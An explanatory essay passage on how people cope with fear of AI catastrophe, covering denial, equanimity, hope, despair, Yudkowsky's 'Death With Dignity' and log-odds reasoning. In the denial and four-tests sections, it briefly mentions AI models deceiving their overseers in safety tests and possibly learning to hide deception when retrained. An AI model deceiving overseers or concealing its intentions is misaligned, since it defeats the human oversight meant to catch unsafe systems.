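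Spencer Greenberg described acceptance in similar terms when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. He meant that a person stops rebelling mentally against reality but may still work as hard as possible to change it. He gave the example of a patient who will probably die within a year but can improve her chances a little. He thought she would do well to accept fully that she may die while doing everything she can to survive. If she insisted that she would definitely live, she might skip treatment, and the thought of death would keep coming back because she had never accepted the possibility.

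Greenberg also explained acceptance as adjusting one's expectations to fit reality. Someone who had $10,000 and lost $3,000 to a scam feels terrible about having $7,000 left, while someone who had $4,000 and unexpectedly gained $3,000 is delighted with the same balance. He said that people prolong their suffering when they keep comparing their lives with an old baseline. A person who grew up expecting a long and familiar future may suffer this way each time she reads about AI.

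This description is helpful, but it rests on analogies rather than a study of people who fear AI. Someone following it could also mistakenly move their baseline to certain death when the evidence suggests only a 10% chance of catastrophe.

### Three forms of denial

In *States of Denial* (2001), the sociologist Stanley Cohen distinguished three kinds of denial: denying that something is happening, denying what it means, and denying what it requires. He was writing about how people respond to atrocities and suffering, but the distinction applies to AI too.

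A person denies the facts if he insists that no AI system has ever deceived its developers and refuses to read the reports of tests in which one did. He denies their importance if he accepts that AI might kill everyone but says it would be no great loss, only because he doesn't want to think about what would be lost. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, responds to this kind of dismissal in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. It argues that a 1% chance of killing eight billion people should matter as much as the certain death of 80 million. Philosophers disagree about whether to weigh small chances this way, so a person can reject this reasoning without being in denial.

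The last form, denial of the implications for action, is the hardest to spot because the person agrees with everything. The sociologist Kari Norgaard found it in a Norwegian town during the unusually warm winter of 2000 to 2001, when late snow delayed the opening of the ski slopes. People knew about climate change and talked about the strange weather, but they rarely connected either with their politics or the way they lived. Doing nothing isn't always denial, though. Someone may have looked for a useful action and found none, or have more urgent things to do, such as caring for a sick parent.

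Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, has described his own denial. In an interview that PauseAI quotes, he asked why he and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton hadn't thought about the danger earlier. He answered that it is very hard for a person's ego to accept that decades of work might be dangerous to humanity. "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it," he said, and he guessed that the same was true of others.

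Bengio understood the technology better than almost anyone, so he is describing a failure to look, not a lack of knowledge. People remember their past motives imperfectly, but his account is more credible than an accusation would be, because it doesn't flatter him. It is weaker evidence about other people's motives. PauseAI goes further and suggests that people dismiss warnings about AI mainly because dismissal is comforting. Some surely do. But people who warn about AI for a living also have careers and reputations that depend on being right, and pointing this out doesn't refute their arguments. A motive is a reason to check someone's argument more carefully, but the argument may still be sound.

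### When denial helps

Denial isn't always harmful. Richard Lazarus, who helped to define coping, came to this view partly through a 1973 study in which he and Frances Cohen interviewed 61 patients the night before routine operations. Some avoided thinking about the surgery, while others had found out all they could about it. The well-informed, watchful patients had more minor complications and stayed in hospital longer. Patients could do little that night to make the operation go better, so watchfulness brought worry without any benefit.

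Other patients could do a great deal to help themselves. In an essay on the costs and benefits of denial, Lazarus described men who had the symptoms of a heart attack and did press-ups or ran upstairs to prove to themselves that nothing was wrong. He concluded that denial does most harm when it stops people taking an action that would help them, and less when no such action exists or when the denial lasts only for the first days after a shock. He also thought it safer to deny what a fact implies, such as how bad the future will be, than to deny the fact itself.

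In a 1987 study by Jacob Levine and colleagues, denial helped men with heart disease while doctors and nurses were caring for them, but hurt them once they had to look after themselves. Men who strongly denied their illness spent fewer days in intensive care than those who didn't. In the year after they went home, however, they followed medical advice less well and spent more days back in hospital.

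By this reasoning, a retired man with no influence over AI may lose little by not thinking about it. An engineer who ignores a warning sign in a model she is about to release is like the man running upstairs. Most people are in between, and their ability to act can change over time. Someone who ignores AI for years may do no harm until an election in which it is a major issue.

### Knowing and living at the same time

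People who are dying can face their death without thinking about it all day. Gary Rodin and Camilla Zimmermann, who work with patients with advanced cancer in Toronto, use the term "double awareness" for the ability to stay engaged with life while knowing that death is near. A woman might sign her will in the morning and plan a trip with her grandchildren in the afternoon. Planning the trip isn't denial, because she can return to thinking about her death when she needs to. A patient who can only plan trips, or only think about dying, has lost half of this awareness.

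This idea explains how people can be calm and still have taken the situation in. Someone who laughs at dinner after reading about AI risk may have understood it very well. But people who worry about AI have a harder task in one respect than the patient, who knows roughly what is coming. They must prepare both for the possibility that their lives will be cut short and for the possibility that they will live another fifty years.

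Hope can also rest on facing a problem or denying it. In work published in 2012, the Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala studied hope about climate change among 723 teenagers and 381 young adults. She called hope constructive when it came from trust in one's own actions or in other people, such as scientists, who were working on the problem. Denial-based hope came from the belief that the problem was exaggerated. In both groups, constructive hope went with more environmentally friendly behaviour, even after Ojala took account of values, knowledge and social influence. Denial-based hope went with less environmentally friendly behaviour among the teenagers.

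A survey that measures only hope would therefore miss the difference. Ojala's results come from questionnaires given at a single point in time, so acting may have made people hopeful, rather than hope leading them to act. Many of the actions she asked about were everyday ones, such as saving energy at home, with no obvious equivalent for AI. The finding still suggests asking hopeful people what their hope is based on.

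### Four tests

Four questions drawn from these accounts may help distinguish equanimity from denial in someone who is calm about AI. Does her estimate of the risk change with the evidence? Can she think about the subject without needing to escape it? Do her plans reflect what she believes? Does she still care what happens? Nobody has tested whether these questions distinguish the two correctly.

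Suppose Ruth and Owen both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10%. One evening, they each read that a new model deceived its overseers in a safety test. Both finish dinner and sleep well.

Ruth had thought the model had a 60% chance of failing this test if the world was heading for catastrophe and a 40% chance if it wasn't. The failure therefore raises her estimate of catastrophe from 10% to about 14% under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. If the model had passed, her estimate would have fallen to about 7%. Owen stays at 10%, which may be reasonable if he has good grounds to think the test was badly designed. But if he finds a new fault in every alarming report and never looks for faults in reassuring ones, he isn't basing his estimate on the evidence.

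Ruth reads the report to the end, talks about it with her sister and then goes to bed. When Owen's sister raises it, he changes the subject. He is entitled to do that, and someone who avoids AI news for a month may simply be resting. It would suggest denial if Owen couldn't look even when he had a reason to, such as before voting. Someone who reads every report until three in the morning doesn't have equanimity either, because he can't put the subject down and may be searching for relief.

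Ruth still pays into her pension because she thinks catastrophe is unlikely, but she also spends an afternoon finding out whether her skills or money could help. She may decide that they can't. Owen talks about the risk but has never asked himself that question. Yet he spent two weekends comparing insurance policies against a flood that he thinks has a 1% chance of damaging his house, and he thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely than that.

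Finally, Ruth would be glad to learn that the danger had passed, and she is sometimes sad that it hasn't. Owen says humans have had a good run. If he means it, he may have lost interest in the outcome, which is the indifference Guhyapati warned about. But he may be making a dark joke, as many frightened people do, so his friends should not judge him by one remark.

A third reader, Dina, puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, close to the median superforecaster's figure for extinction in the 2022 tournament. She reads the same report and is just as calm. She thinks the testers' instructions pushed the model towards deception, and she expects developers to correct such behaviour before it becomes dangerous. She can say what would change her mind, such as good evidence that retraining only teaches models to hide their deception. She plans for a long life because she expects one, and she would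 be horrified to be wrong. Dina passes all four tests. She may be mistaken, but a low estimate alone doesn't show that she is in denial.

A high estimate doesn't guarantee honesty either. Karl puts the chance of catastrophe at 95%. When a model fails a safety test, he says it proves his point. When another model passes, he says it has learned to hide its intentions, and he becomes even more worried. A model might do this, so Karl can reasonably treat a pass as weak evidence of safety. But if a failure should raise his estimate, a pass has to lower it at least slightly. Otherwise he could raise his estimate without waiting for the result.

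Karl may resist good news because he fears the disappointment of false hope, or because he gave up a career or a relationship when he expected no future. His certainty has also spared him the strain of waiting. His denial is harder for other people to notice than Owen's because he looks like a man who has faced the worst.

### Is mildly false optimism healthy?

All of this assumes that people can see their situation accurately and still live well. Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown challenged that assumption in a 1988 review, *Illusion and Well-Being*, which argued that mentally healthy people typically think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic about their futures. In their view, these illusions help people be happy, care for others and work productively, while mildly depressed people often see themselves more accurately. If they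 were right, a person who slightly underrates the danger of AI might be healthier and more useful than Ruth.

In a later study of gay men with AIDS, which Taylor and her colleagues published in 1994, those who scored high on "realistic acceptance" of their illness died about nine months sooner than those who scored low. The study was small and took place before effective treatment existed. The researchers took account of several measures of health, but men who were closer to death may have sensed it and scored higher on acceptance as a result. The scale also covered preparing for the worst, which may be closer to resignation than to the acceptance Greenberg described.

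In 1994 Randall Colvin and Jack Block replied that much of Taylor and Brown's evidence did not show illusions. If most people rate themselves above average, some of them must be wrong, but any particular person may be right, so a researcher needs to know the truth before calling a belief an illusion. The next year Colvin, Block and David Funder used the judgements of friends and trained observers as a standard. People who rated themselves more favourably than the friends and observers rated them tended to have poorer social skills and worse psychological adjustment.

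Newer evidence supports parts of both positions. Michael Dufner and colleagues combined results from nearly 300 samples in 2019 and found that people who see themselves too favourably tend to be more satisfied with their lives. The benefits for their relationships were less consistent, and for some kinds of self-flattery those benefits faded as other people got to know them. Michael Moore and David Fresco pooled 75 studies of whether depressed people are more realistic than others and found only a tiny effect.

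David de Meza and Chris Dawson studied forecasts more directly, following about 1,600 people in Britain over 18 years and comparing how each expected their finances to change with what happened. Those with accurate expectations had higher well-being than both optimists and pessimists. The study can't show that accuracy made them happier, but it counts against the idea that people generally need false forecasts to feel well.

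In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), Julia Galef pointed out that people can often comfort themselves without deceiving themselves. They can make a plan, notice what is still good in a situation or remember that it could be worse. A man who can't sleep after reading about AI doesn't need the false belief that the danger is imaginary if he can get to sleep by remembering that he has already written to his representative and can do nothing more before morning.

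People can often find a true thought that helps them cope, but Galef doesn't prove that they always can, and someone in the first days of a shock may need to avoid thinking about it for a while. The case for deliberate optimism about AI is weaker than the case for thinking a little too well of oneself. Someone who overrates their own charm suffers much of the harm themselves, but a minister or engineer who underrates a danger to everyone may harm people who never chose the illusion. Aiming for a mild illusion also requires knowing the true odds, and nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe.

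## Is despair ever a reasonable response?

A person who rejects false optimism may conclude that humanity's chances are very low, and her friends may say she is in despair. People use that word for a low estimate of success, for a painful feeling and for giving up, which often occur together but don't have to. A surgeon may operate on a patient she expects to lose. A student at the top of his class may feel hopeless about medical school while believing that he will pass. A man may feel little about the odds of an AI catastrophe and still stop planning for his old age.

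An estimate of the odds is reasonable if the evidence supports it, and a feeling is reasonable if it fits the situation. Giving up is reasonable only if further effort is no longer worthwhile. So someone can correctly judge that the odds are terrible, and reasonably feel sad about them, but still be wrong to give up.

### What separates hope from despair

On the standard philosophical account, to hope for something is to desire it and believe that it is possible but not certain. People can despair of things they think could happen, which counts against the philosopher Trudy Govier's definition of despair as the belief that the desired thing is impossible. In *Despair*, Milona and Stockdale (2025) describe a cat owner who knows that her cat could live to 20 and badly wants that to happen, but despairs of it.

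Adrienne Martin sharpened the difficulty in a 2014 book on hope by imagining two patients with terminal cancer, Bess and Alan, who join an early trial of a new drug. Both would love to be cured and put the chance at about 1%. Bess calls that 1% her lifeline. Alan takes part to help future patients and doesn't treat his own recovery as something that might really happen. Since their desires and beliefs match, the standard account can't explain why Bess hopes and Alan despairs.

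According to Martin, Bess and Alan disagree about what a 1% chance justifies. Bess thinks it is enough to justify imagining her recovery, making tentative plans for it and acting on her wish to live. Alan thinks it is too small to justify any of these. Neither is mistaken about the drug, and a better estimate of its effects would not settle their disagreement.

Ariel Meirav proposed a different answer in 2009. In his view, a hopeful person sees at least some of the outside forces that will decide the outcome as helpful, while a despairing person sees none of them that way. Two people could have the same p(doom), yet one could hope while the other despairs because only the first trusts governments to act well in a crisis. Milona and Stockdale object that people also despair of themselves. Someone with an addiction may have a loving family and excellent treatment but still despair because he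 has given up on his own ability to recover.

Milona and Stockdale classify despair as a form of sadness, an emotion in which something seems lost. A person in despair believes or feels that an outcome they want won't occur, and sees no good reason left to take it seriously, whether by working for it, preparing for it or finding out if it has happened. This loss of reasons seems decisive, so there seems to be no point. An injured athlete who can't play in the final has lost her reasons to train for it, but she isn't in despair if she still watches and cheers. Someone with no influence over AI can hope in the same way.

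On this view despair is an emotion, so a person can't stop feeling it just by deciding to, and it can persist against their own judgement, as it does in the medical student. It can also coexist with hope, because someone may still feel drawn to an outcome when her reasons for pursuing it seem defeated. A woman who says that part of her can't help hoping may therefore be describing herself accurately.

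This account also suggests that despair can be mistaken, just as fear is mistaken when it presents a harmless spider as dangerous. Despair presents a person's reasons to act as defeated, so it is mistaken if she still has good reasons to act, however low the odds are and even if her sadness is understandable.

### What hope does for people, and to them

Bovens (2021), in *Coping*, adds a third ingredient to hope, mental imaging. Someone who would like a favourite singer to visit her town, and thinks it could happen, isn't hoping for it if the idea hardly crosses her mind. This doesn't fully separate Bess from Alan, since Alan might picture his recovery in detail and despair more as a result. But mental imaging does explain much of hope's effect. Picturing a good outcome gives people some rest from their troubles, strengthens their resolve and leads them to look for ways to reach it. It can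 also change what they want. A researcher who often imagines a safe future may notice that she doesn't mind whose method brings it about, and drop her own project for a better one.

Hope also gives people the courage to take good gambles. Bovens retells a story by the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered a colleague a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The toss was worth $50 on average, but the colleague would agree only if he could play a hundred times, which would make the chance of losing money overall less than 1 in 2,000. Bovens thinks he should have taken the single toss too, because life offers a long series of good gambles and people who accept them do well in the end. That is sound advice for someone applying for jobs or starting research projects, but it doesn't apply to gambles with humanity's survival, because after one loss there would be no later gambles to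 make up for it.

Bovens is equally clear that hope can do harm. People who hope that a partner will stop drinking may stay too long, and people who hope that a mark on their skin is harmless may not have it checked. Hope can also turn into wishful thinking. Hoping to jump a creek may help someone jump further, and people then treat hopes about the weather as if they could also affect the outcome. An engineer's hope for her own safety project is a little like hoping to make the jump. A member of the public's hope that AI companies will sort everything out is like a hope for good weather, and if he does nothing else, it resembles the denial-based hope that Ojala found in teenagers.

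In *Hopeful Pessimism*, a 2025 book about the climate crisis, the philosopher Mara van der Lugt argues that pessimism is compatible with hope, and that the attitudes to avoid are fatalism and self-serving resignation. She thinks people should work for change without expecting anything from it except the knowledge that they did their moral duty. *Espérer à l'ère de la crise climatique* (Rochelle, 2025) describes this as a course between resignation, blind panic and false hope. Van der Lugt's model is Greta Thunberg, who told an audience at Davos "I don't want your hope" (New Humanist, *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness*).

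Her position fits someone who expects an AI catastrophe and works to prevent it anyway. But climate campaigners can count partial successes, because even slightly less warming reduces the harm. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, so a person could work to prevent it for twenty years without seeing any result.

### "Death With Dignity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to solve this problem of motivation in an essay he published on 1 April 2022. He announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, had adopted a strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that no existing plan for making superhuman AI safe had a realistic chance of working, and that even if the most careful companies understood the danger and stopped, another would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Doubling humanity's chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%", and few people can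 stay motivated by that. He therefore proposed a goal they could reach, which was to help humanity die with more dignity by improving its chance of survival, even slightly.

Despite the title, Yudkowsky rejected resignation. He thought it ridiculous to equate dignity with giving up a hopeless fight, since giving up would not improve the chance of survival. He admitted that he was working less hard than before. He had made his greatest efforts when the odds seemed closer to 50%, had partly burned himself out, and felt he could now be a little kinder to himself. He also allowed that his understanding of AI might turn out to be wrong in some helpful way, which people who had prepared well could take advantage of.

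In much of the essay, Yudkowsky warns about what desperate people do. Some assume whatever their plan needs, on the grounds that everyone will die otherwise. Suppose a campaigner assumes that rival companies will cooperate, that a new safety technique will work and that researchers will have ten years to perfect it. If each assumption has an independent 20% chance of being true, all three will be true only 0.8% of the time, and her plan may be useless otherwise. Yudkowsky thought that people who allow themselves one convenient assumption usually make more.

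Others lie or do something drastic because the stakes seem to excuse it. Yudkowsky compared them to someone who robs a bank to help the poor, forgetting that he may be caught, that people need to trust banks and that he will disgrace his own cause. He said unethical schemes to save the world wouldn't work, so people would abandon their principles for nothing.

One reader objected that people should break ethical rules if doing so really would improve the odds. A defender of the essay answered that people who believe they have found such a case are usually wrong, often about whether the act would help or harm. That answer is convincing, because a frightened person acting alone is badly placed to judge, and the mistake will harm other people.

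### Measuring dignity in log odds

Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a 20% chance gives odds of 0.25, or one to four. The log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, doubling the odds always adds one unit, called a bit.

| Change in the chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
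| 0.01% to 0.02% | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 5% to 6% | 1 | 0.28 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.00 |

People who think the situation is nearly hopeless can therefore earn as much dignity as people who think it is evenly balanced, although they improve humanity's chances by only about 1/1,700 as much. This lets them have partial successes even though the outcome itself is all or nothing.

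A short summary, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, argues that this change of goal is safer than a change of belief, which it calls "hope". Someone who talks herself into thinking survival is likely will also start to misjudge companies, research and her own plans, because her beliefs depend on one another. Out of loyalty to the truth, *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* also rejects finding hope in the thought that "there's a chance". But Bess hopes without believing anything false. Honesty requires her to keep her estimate at 1%, but she can still care about that 1%. The danger, as Bovens described, is that a person who often pictures a cure may gradually come to expect it.

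Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so the two measures always rank certain outcomes in the same order. They can rank gambles differently. Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of survival and must choose between two policies. A cautious policy would raise the chance to 6% for certain, while a bold policy is equally likely to raise it to 10% or lower it to 2.5%. The bold policy has the higher average probability, 6.25%, but the cautious policy has the higher average log odds. In natural logarithms, the log odds of 6% are −2.75, while those of 10% and 2.5% are −2.20 and −3.66, which average −2.93.

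| Choice | Average chance of survival | Average log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither policy | 5% | −2.94 |
| Cautious policy | 6% | −2.75 |
| Bold policy | 6.25% | −2.93 |

The bold policy gives humanity the best chance of survival, but on log odds it is barely better than doing nothing, because at low probabilities halving the chance loses about as many bits as doubling it gains. Above 50%, average log odds favor gambles instead. For example, an even gamble between a 90% and a 97.5% chance of survival has higher average log odds (2.93) than a certain 94% chance (2.75), although the gamble gives only a 93.75% chance overall.

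The ranking also depends on when people score the policies. Before anyone knows how the bold policy has turned out, its overall chance of survival is 6.25%, which gives log odds of −2.71 and beats the cautious policy. If people instead average the scores of its two possible results, the bold policy ranks below the cautious one.

Taken literally, this measure gives people a reason to avoid knowledge, even though the essay tells them to face reality. Suppose researchers put survival at 6.25% because they think the true figure is equally likely to be 10% or 2.5%. A test could show which figure is right without changing the danger. But their average score would fall from −2.71 to −2.93, so anyone who took the measure literally would refuse the test.

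Defenders treat the measure as a short-run rule of thumb, with the probability of survival itself still the final aim. A gambler who expects many more bets shouldn't stake all her money on a 51% chance of doubling it, because a loss would leave her nothing to bet later. Similarly, people who expect more opportunities to multiply humanity's odds should protect the chance they already have.

That defence is fair, but it works only if the later opportunities come. Anyone who confidently expects a long run of improvements should already have raised her estimate. For a last, irreversible choice, a person who cares only about whether humanity survives should use plain probability and choose the bold policy.

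### Playing to your outs

Ladish answered within days, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He took "play to your outs" from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still let her win. Suppose a defensive move would only delay her defeat, but an attack will win if her next card is one of the two she needs among the 40 left in her deck. She should attack, even though she will lose 95% of the time, and she can do so without fooling herself about the odds.

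Ladish thought he was recommending Yudkowsky's strategy under a better name. He associated "dying with dignity" with terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and he found the phrase depressing. A leading researcher had also told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their own motivation. But the two names can lead to different choices. A card player wants the highest chance of winning, so she would choose the bold policy, while someone who collects dignity step by step would choose the cautious one.

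Several readers of the post objected that a card player knows what is left in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways to avoid an AI catastrophe. Someone who sees only one way out may ruin others without noticing. She might attack a company whose help would later have made a treaty possible. The situation may also be less dire than she thinks, and a desperate move could then throw away a good chance. One reader pointed out that it is much easier to invent a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless people could outweigh many sensible ones. Ladish agreed that this concern was legitimate. He had said in the post that playing to one's outs might mostly mean looking for them.

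The evidence on whether Yudkowsky's framing demoralises people is anecdotal and mixed. One reader said his essay had helped persuade them to work on AI safety. Another thought his goal amounted to giving up, and a third said the essay had brought them to tears. A colleague of Yudkowsky's advised people to try different attitudes and keep the one that works. This is good advice for private use, but it doesn't help someone choose a public slogan, because despairing readers will see the slogan too.

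MIRI's leaders lost confidence in one plan but kept working toward the same aim with another. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

### From low odds to giving up

Trying to prevent catastrophe is pointless only if effort can't change the odds. People who argue for giving up usually reason that catastrophe is almost certain, but something almost certain can still be made less likely. If humanity has a 2% chance of surviving when people act and a 1% chance when they don't, their effort matters a great deal, although they will probably fail. Effort would be useless, despite the better odds, if the chance of survival were 60% whatever anyone did.

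The arithmetic that PauseAI applied to small risks also works for small improvements. Raising the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% would save 800,000 of eight billion people on average. If 10,000 people contributed equally, each would account for 80 of those lives, so low odds alone don't make effort pointless. Still, nobody could measure such a small change, and these people might achieve nothing or make things worse.

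A better version of the argument is that effort achieves less when the odds are very low. Yudkowsky pictured success as a logistic curve, a stretched S that is flat at both ends. Its slope at any point is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival, so a small push achieves roughly 25 times less at 1% than at 50%. If the curve is right, someone whose estimate has fallen that far has a good reason to move some of her effort elsewhere. But the slope is just as shallow at 99%, so a confident optimist has the same reason to relax.

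Some people can't do much about AI risk. A nurse with two jobs and a sick father may look into AI policy, find nothing useful that she could do, and reasonably decide to stop working on the problem. She can still hope for a good outcome, vote when it matters and prepare for a long life. She can check her own options to see whether she can help, but she would need far more evidence to conclude that nothing anyone does can help.

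Someone who has given up hope of success may still have another reason to act, as Alan did when he joined the trial. A researcher who thinks extinction is inevitable might still work to delay it, because an extra year of life for eight billion people is worth having.

### Is certainty of doom overconfident?

Spencer Greenberg argues that people who are sure of doom are overconfident. Nobody has built superhuman AI before, and even close colleagues disagree about what it would do. In a survey around 2021, five MIRI researchers' estimates of the risk from AI ranged from 66% to 98%.

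Allowing for mistakes in one's reasoning can change an extreme estimate a great deal. Suppose a woman's arguments lead her to put the risk of AI catastrophe at 99%, but she admits a one-in-four chance that they contain a serious mistake. If they do, she would put the risk at 10%. Her overall estimate should then be about 77%, which raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1% to 23%.

Extreme confidence isn't always a mistake, though. Anyone can be more than 99.9% sure that a particular lottery ticket will lose. If survival requires five independent things to go right, and each has a 50% chance, the chance of survival is only about 3%. But if catastrophe requires five independent things to go wrong, and each has an 80% chance, the risk is about 33%. Yudkowsky thinks survival requires a long list of conditions, while many sceptics think catastrophe does, and calling him overconfident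 doesn't settle who is right.

The charge of overconfidence also applies to very low estimates. *Dying with whimsy* calls it overconfident to put the risk of extinction-level events either below 10% or above 90%. By that standard, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, whose estimate was well below 1%, was overconfident too. Anyone who thinks those forecasters had good reasons for an extreme figure has to consider pessimists' reasons for theirs.

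Yudkowsky answered that his errors would probably make things worse, since an engineer who misunderstands rockets usually gets an explosion rather than a better flight. He may be right about how often bad surprises occur. But when the chance of survival is already 1%, bad news can lower it by only one percentage point, while good news could raise it by far more. Suppose there is a 1-in-50 chance of a discovery that would raise the chance of survival to 40%. For the average to be 1%, the chance must fall to about 0.2% in the other 49 cases. A pessimist can therefore expect bad news 98% of the time and still have a good reason to be ready for good news.

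Doubt about one's own pessimism is also a reason to keep working. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to a bleak picture, where humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, and a 10% chance to a better one, where it has a 40% chance. A project that doubled the odds of survival would raise the chance to 0.2% in the bleak picture and to 57% in the better one. Overall, it would add 1.8 percentage points to the chance of survival, and 95% of that gain would come from the picture she thinks is probably wrong. Yudkowsky warned against pretending that a better picture is true, but she only has to give it the 10% chance she thinks it deserves.

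Greenberg's reply therefore works well against certainty and against giving up because of it. It works less well for someone who has considered how she might be wrong and still puts the risk at 77%, because she isn't certain and still has plenty to be sad about.

### The case for despair

Grief can be fitting even when it helps nobody. A widow doesn't need to show that her sadness is useful. People who think an AI catastrophe is likely have also lost something, the safe and familiar future they once took for granted, and their sadness about that loss fits their beliefs. On Milona and Stockdale's account, sadness becomes despair only when people also see no reason left to act, and they can grieve for years without reaching that point.

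Despair can also correct misplaced hope. A scientist who despairs of a method that has failed for ten years may put her time and money into something better. A citizen who stops believing that companies will regulate themselves may start asking for laws. Thunberg was partly making this point when she complained about hope. In these cases people despair of a particular plan or institution, often because they still care about the larger aim.

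Giving up on the aim itself is harder to defend. Rushkoff (2026), in *Embracing Apocalypse*, suggests that surrender may be a necessary adaptation to a world in crisis. He begins by saying that everyone is going to die, and that the only real question is whether we die one by one or all together. This may calm some readers as advice about accepting mortality, but the two ways of dying are enormously different, because people who die one by one usually leave children, friends and unfinished work behind, while an extinction leaves nobody to carry anything on.

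Despair is most dangerous when it spreads from one aim to the rest of a person's life. Milona and Stockdale imagine a climate scientist who loses custody of her children and then sees no point in her research either, because motherhood was everything to her. Someone whose only purpose is preventing an AI catastrophe faces a similar risk. If she comes to feel that she has no reason to go on living, she needs urgent help, however likely she thinks a catastrophe is. Milona and Stockdale think that other loves and projects make people more resilient, and that friends often remind a despairing person of them.

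## How do people who expect catastrophe say they stay sane?

People who expect an AI catastrophe have written a good deal about how they cope, mostly on the web forum LessWrong and related forums. Some change the story they tell about themselves. Others change what they pay attention to, how they judge success or whom they spend time with, and a few change what they believe. Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected many of these accounts in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* and warned that an approach that suits one person may be bad for another.

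### The story one tells about oneself

Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he is coping with the end of the world. He usually answers that he has a great distaste for drama and remembers that it isn't about him. He gave a longer answer in December 2025 in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, where he described three methods and said he doubted they would help anyone else.

The first way is to refuse to act like a stock character. Yudkowsky, who writes fiction, thinks a character who goes mad as the world ends is a cliché, and he doesn't want to be one. He began doing this at about nine, when he decided not to grow up like Raistlin Majere, a brilliant and bitter wizard in a series of fantasy novels. In his view, an intelligent character wouldn't magnify her own distress until she acted badly, even if doing so made a better scene.

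Yudkowsky's second method is not to make the event about himself. Long ago he met someone who expected to build a human-level AI and who, after talking to him, began agonising over having almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky didn't think this person had been anywhere near success, but he was more annoyed that they had found a new way to make the story about themselves. He had made a similar mistake himself, spending his teenage years trying to speed up self-improving AI. He worked out where he had gone wrong and changed his approach without any great show of remorse.

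Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write the essay, said this attitude had helped him when he noticed himself becoming melodramatic about the risk. It is less helpful to people who are frightened but not melodramatic. One reader had no plans to go insane but was "pretty anxious about everyone dying" and had been sleeping badly. The reader's girlfriend pointed out that *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, might not be ideal bedtime reading. The reader stopped reading it and slept well again.

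### Deciding not to break down

Yudkowsky's third method is to decide to stay sane, which he does by not rehearsing a breakdown. He thinks that people who keep telling themselves it would be natural to go mad may come to treat this as an instruction. For example, if a researcher often pictures herself falling apart when the next alarming model comes out, she will already have that response prepared when it does.

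He explained how this works by describing a trick for getting out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few moments and lets the picture turn into the movement. He treats the picture as a plan, even though it feels like a prediction, and he doesn't try to persuade himself that he is more likely to get up than his past record suggests.

People can choose what they will try to do, but they should change their predictions of what will happen only in response to evidence. A woman who has overslept on half of her recent mornings can plan to get up at six tomorrow and still put her chance of managing it at about 50%. If she talks herself into being certain, her belief reflects what she wants rather than the evidence. Yudkowsky accepts that such beliefs are sometimes self-fulfilling, but he rejects them because he wants to keep questions of fact completely separate from questions about which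 beliefs would be useful.

Deciding and predicting are harder to separate in practice, because plans affect what people do. One reader argued that anyone making a complicated plan has to keep switching between deciding what to do and predicting what she will do. The woman can still tell them apart, since another bad morning should lower her estimate but she can keep the same plan.

Yudkowsky expected almost nobody to copy him successfully, because he has practised these mental habits for so long that he hardly notices them and because he doesn't have many of the problems other people have. He thought medication would probably help more than clearer thinking if someone behaves strangely because of a problem with brain chemistry. He also didn't claim that people can choose not to suffer. When he called sanity a "skill issue", he meant that people might be able to learn it, not that they should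 feel bad if they haven't.

The advice may still help a few people a great deal. One reader once asked a friend with anorexia whether she had considered not being anorexic, and two weeks later the friend thanked the reader for helping to cure her. But the reader expected the question to be useless to more than 95% of people in her position.

Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, raised a more basic objection. He thought the end of the world was so unlike anything people had dealt with before that they might no longer know what a sane response was, even if they avoided doing things they could see were crazy. For example, someone who found meaning in hoping to leave a mark on the world won't know what to do if the world is going to end.

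The reply he got was a base plan, "Stay still, die quietly", which anyone could replace if they thought of something better. This is a useful minimum for someone tempted to do something desperate, since doing nothing is better than doing harm, but it doesn't help her decide what to do next week. Another reader pointed out that staying sane means taking in the new situation and acting sensibly in it, which is much harder than not acting rashly. Other people have described in more detail how to do that.

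### Where to look

Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, wrote *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* in 2025, after becoming a parent. Ruby compared the situation to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everyone has the illness. Ruby rejects any calm that depends on not thinking about the danger, because someone who never thinks about it is hardly better off than someone who doesn't believe in it.

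Ruby instead suggests letting fear and grief stay without fighting them. On this view, people can tolerate nearly every emotion and feel several at once, so a parent can enjoy a meal with her child while part of her is still sad. Ruby would have people change a painful feeling mainly by making their beliefs more accurate or by changing the world. Distraction is also acceptable unless it makes a person worse at dealing with the problem, so a weekend of board games is fine but filling every evening with television to avoid a decision is not.

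Ruby also described feeling drawn to a higher p(doom), because certainty seemed easier to bear than doubt and bad news would then hurt less. Ruby resisted this and left open perhaps a 3% or 5% chance that things would go well, because nobody had built such an AI before.

Gretta Duleba was a therapist for years before she joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *For every ailment under the sun*, a speech for Secular Solstice (a winter gathering with songs and talks), she told people to sort their worries into things they could control and things they couldn't. The Stoics made a similar division, but Duleba makes room for grief over what she can't control, where Epictetus advised indifference. She has three children, and when she lets herself imagine that their lives may be cut short, she can barely breathe. She has noticed that her body can't keep this up for long. The pain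 peaks and recedes, and she sees that she and her children are still here. Then she does something else and returns to the grief another time.
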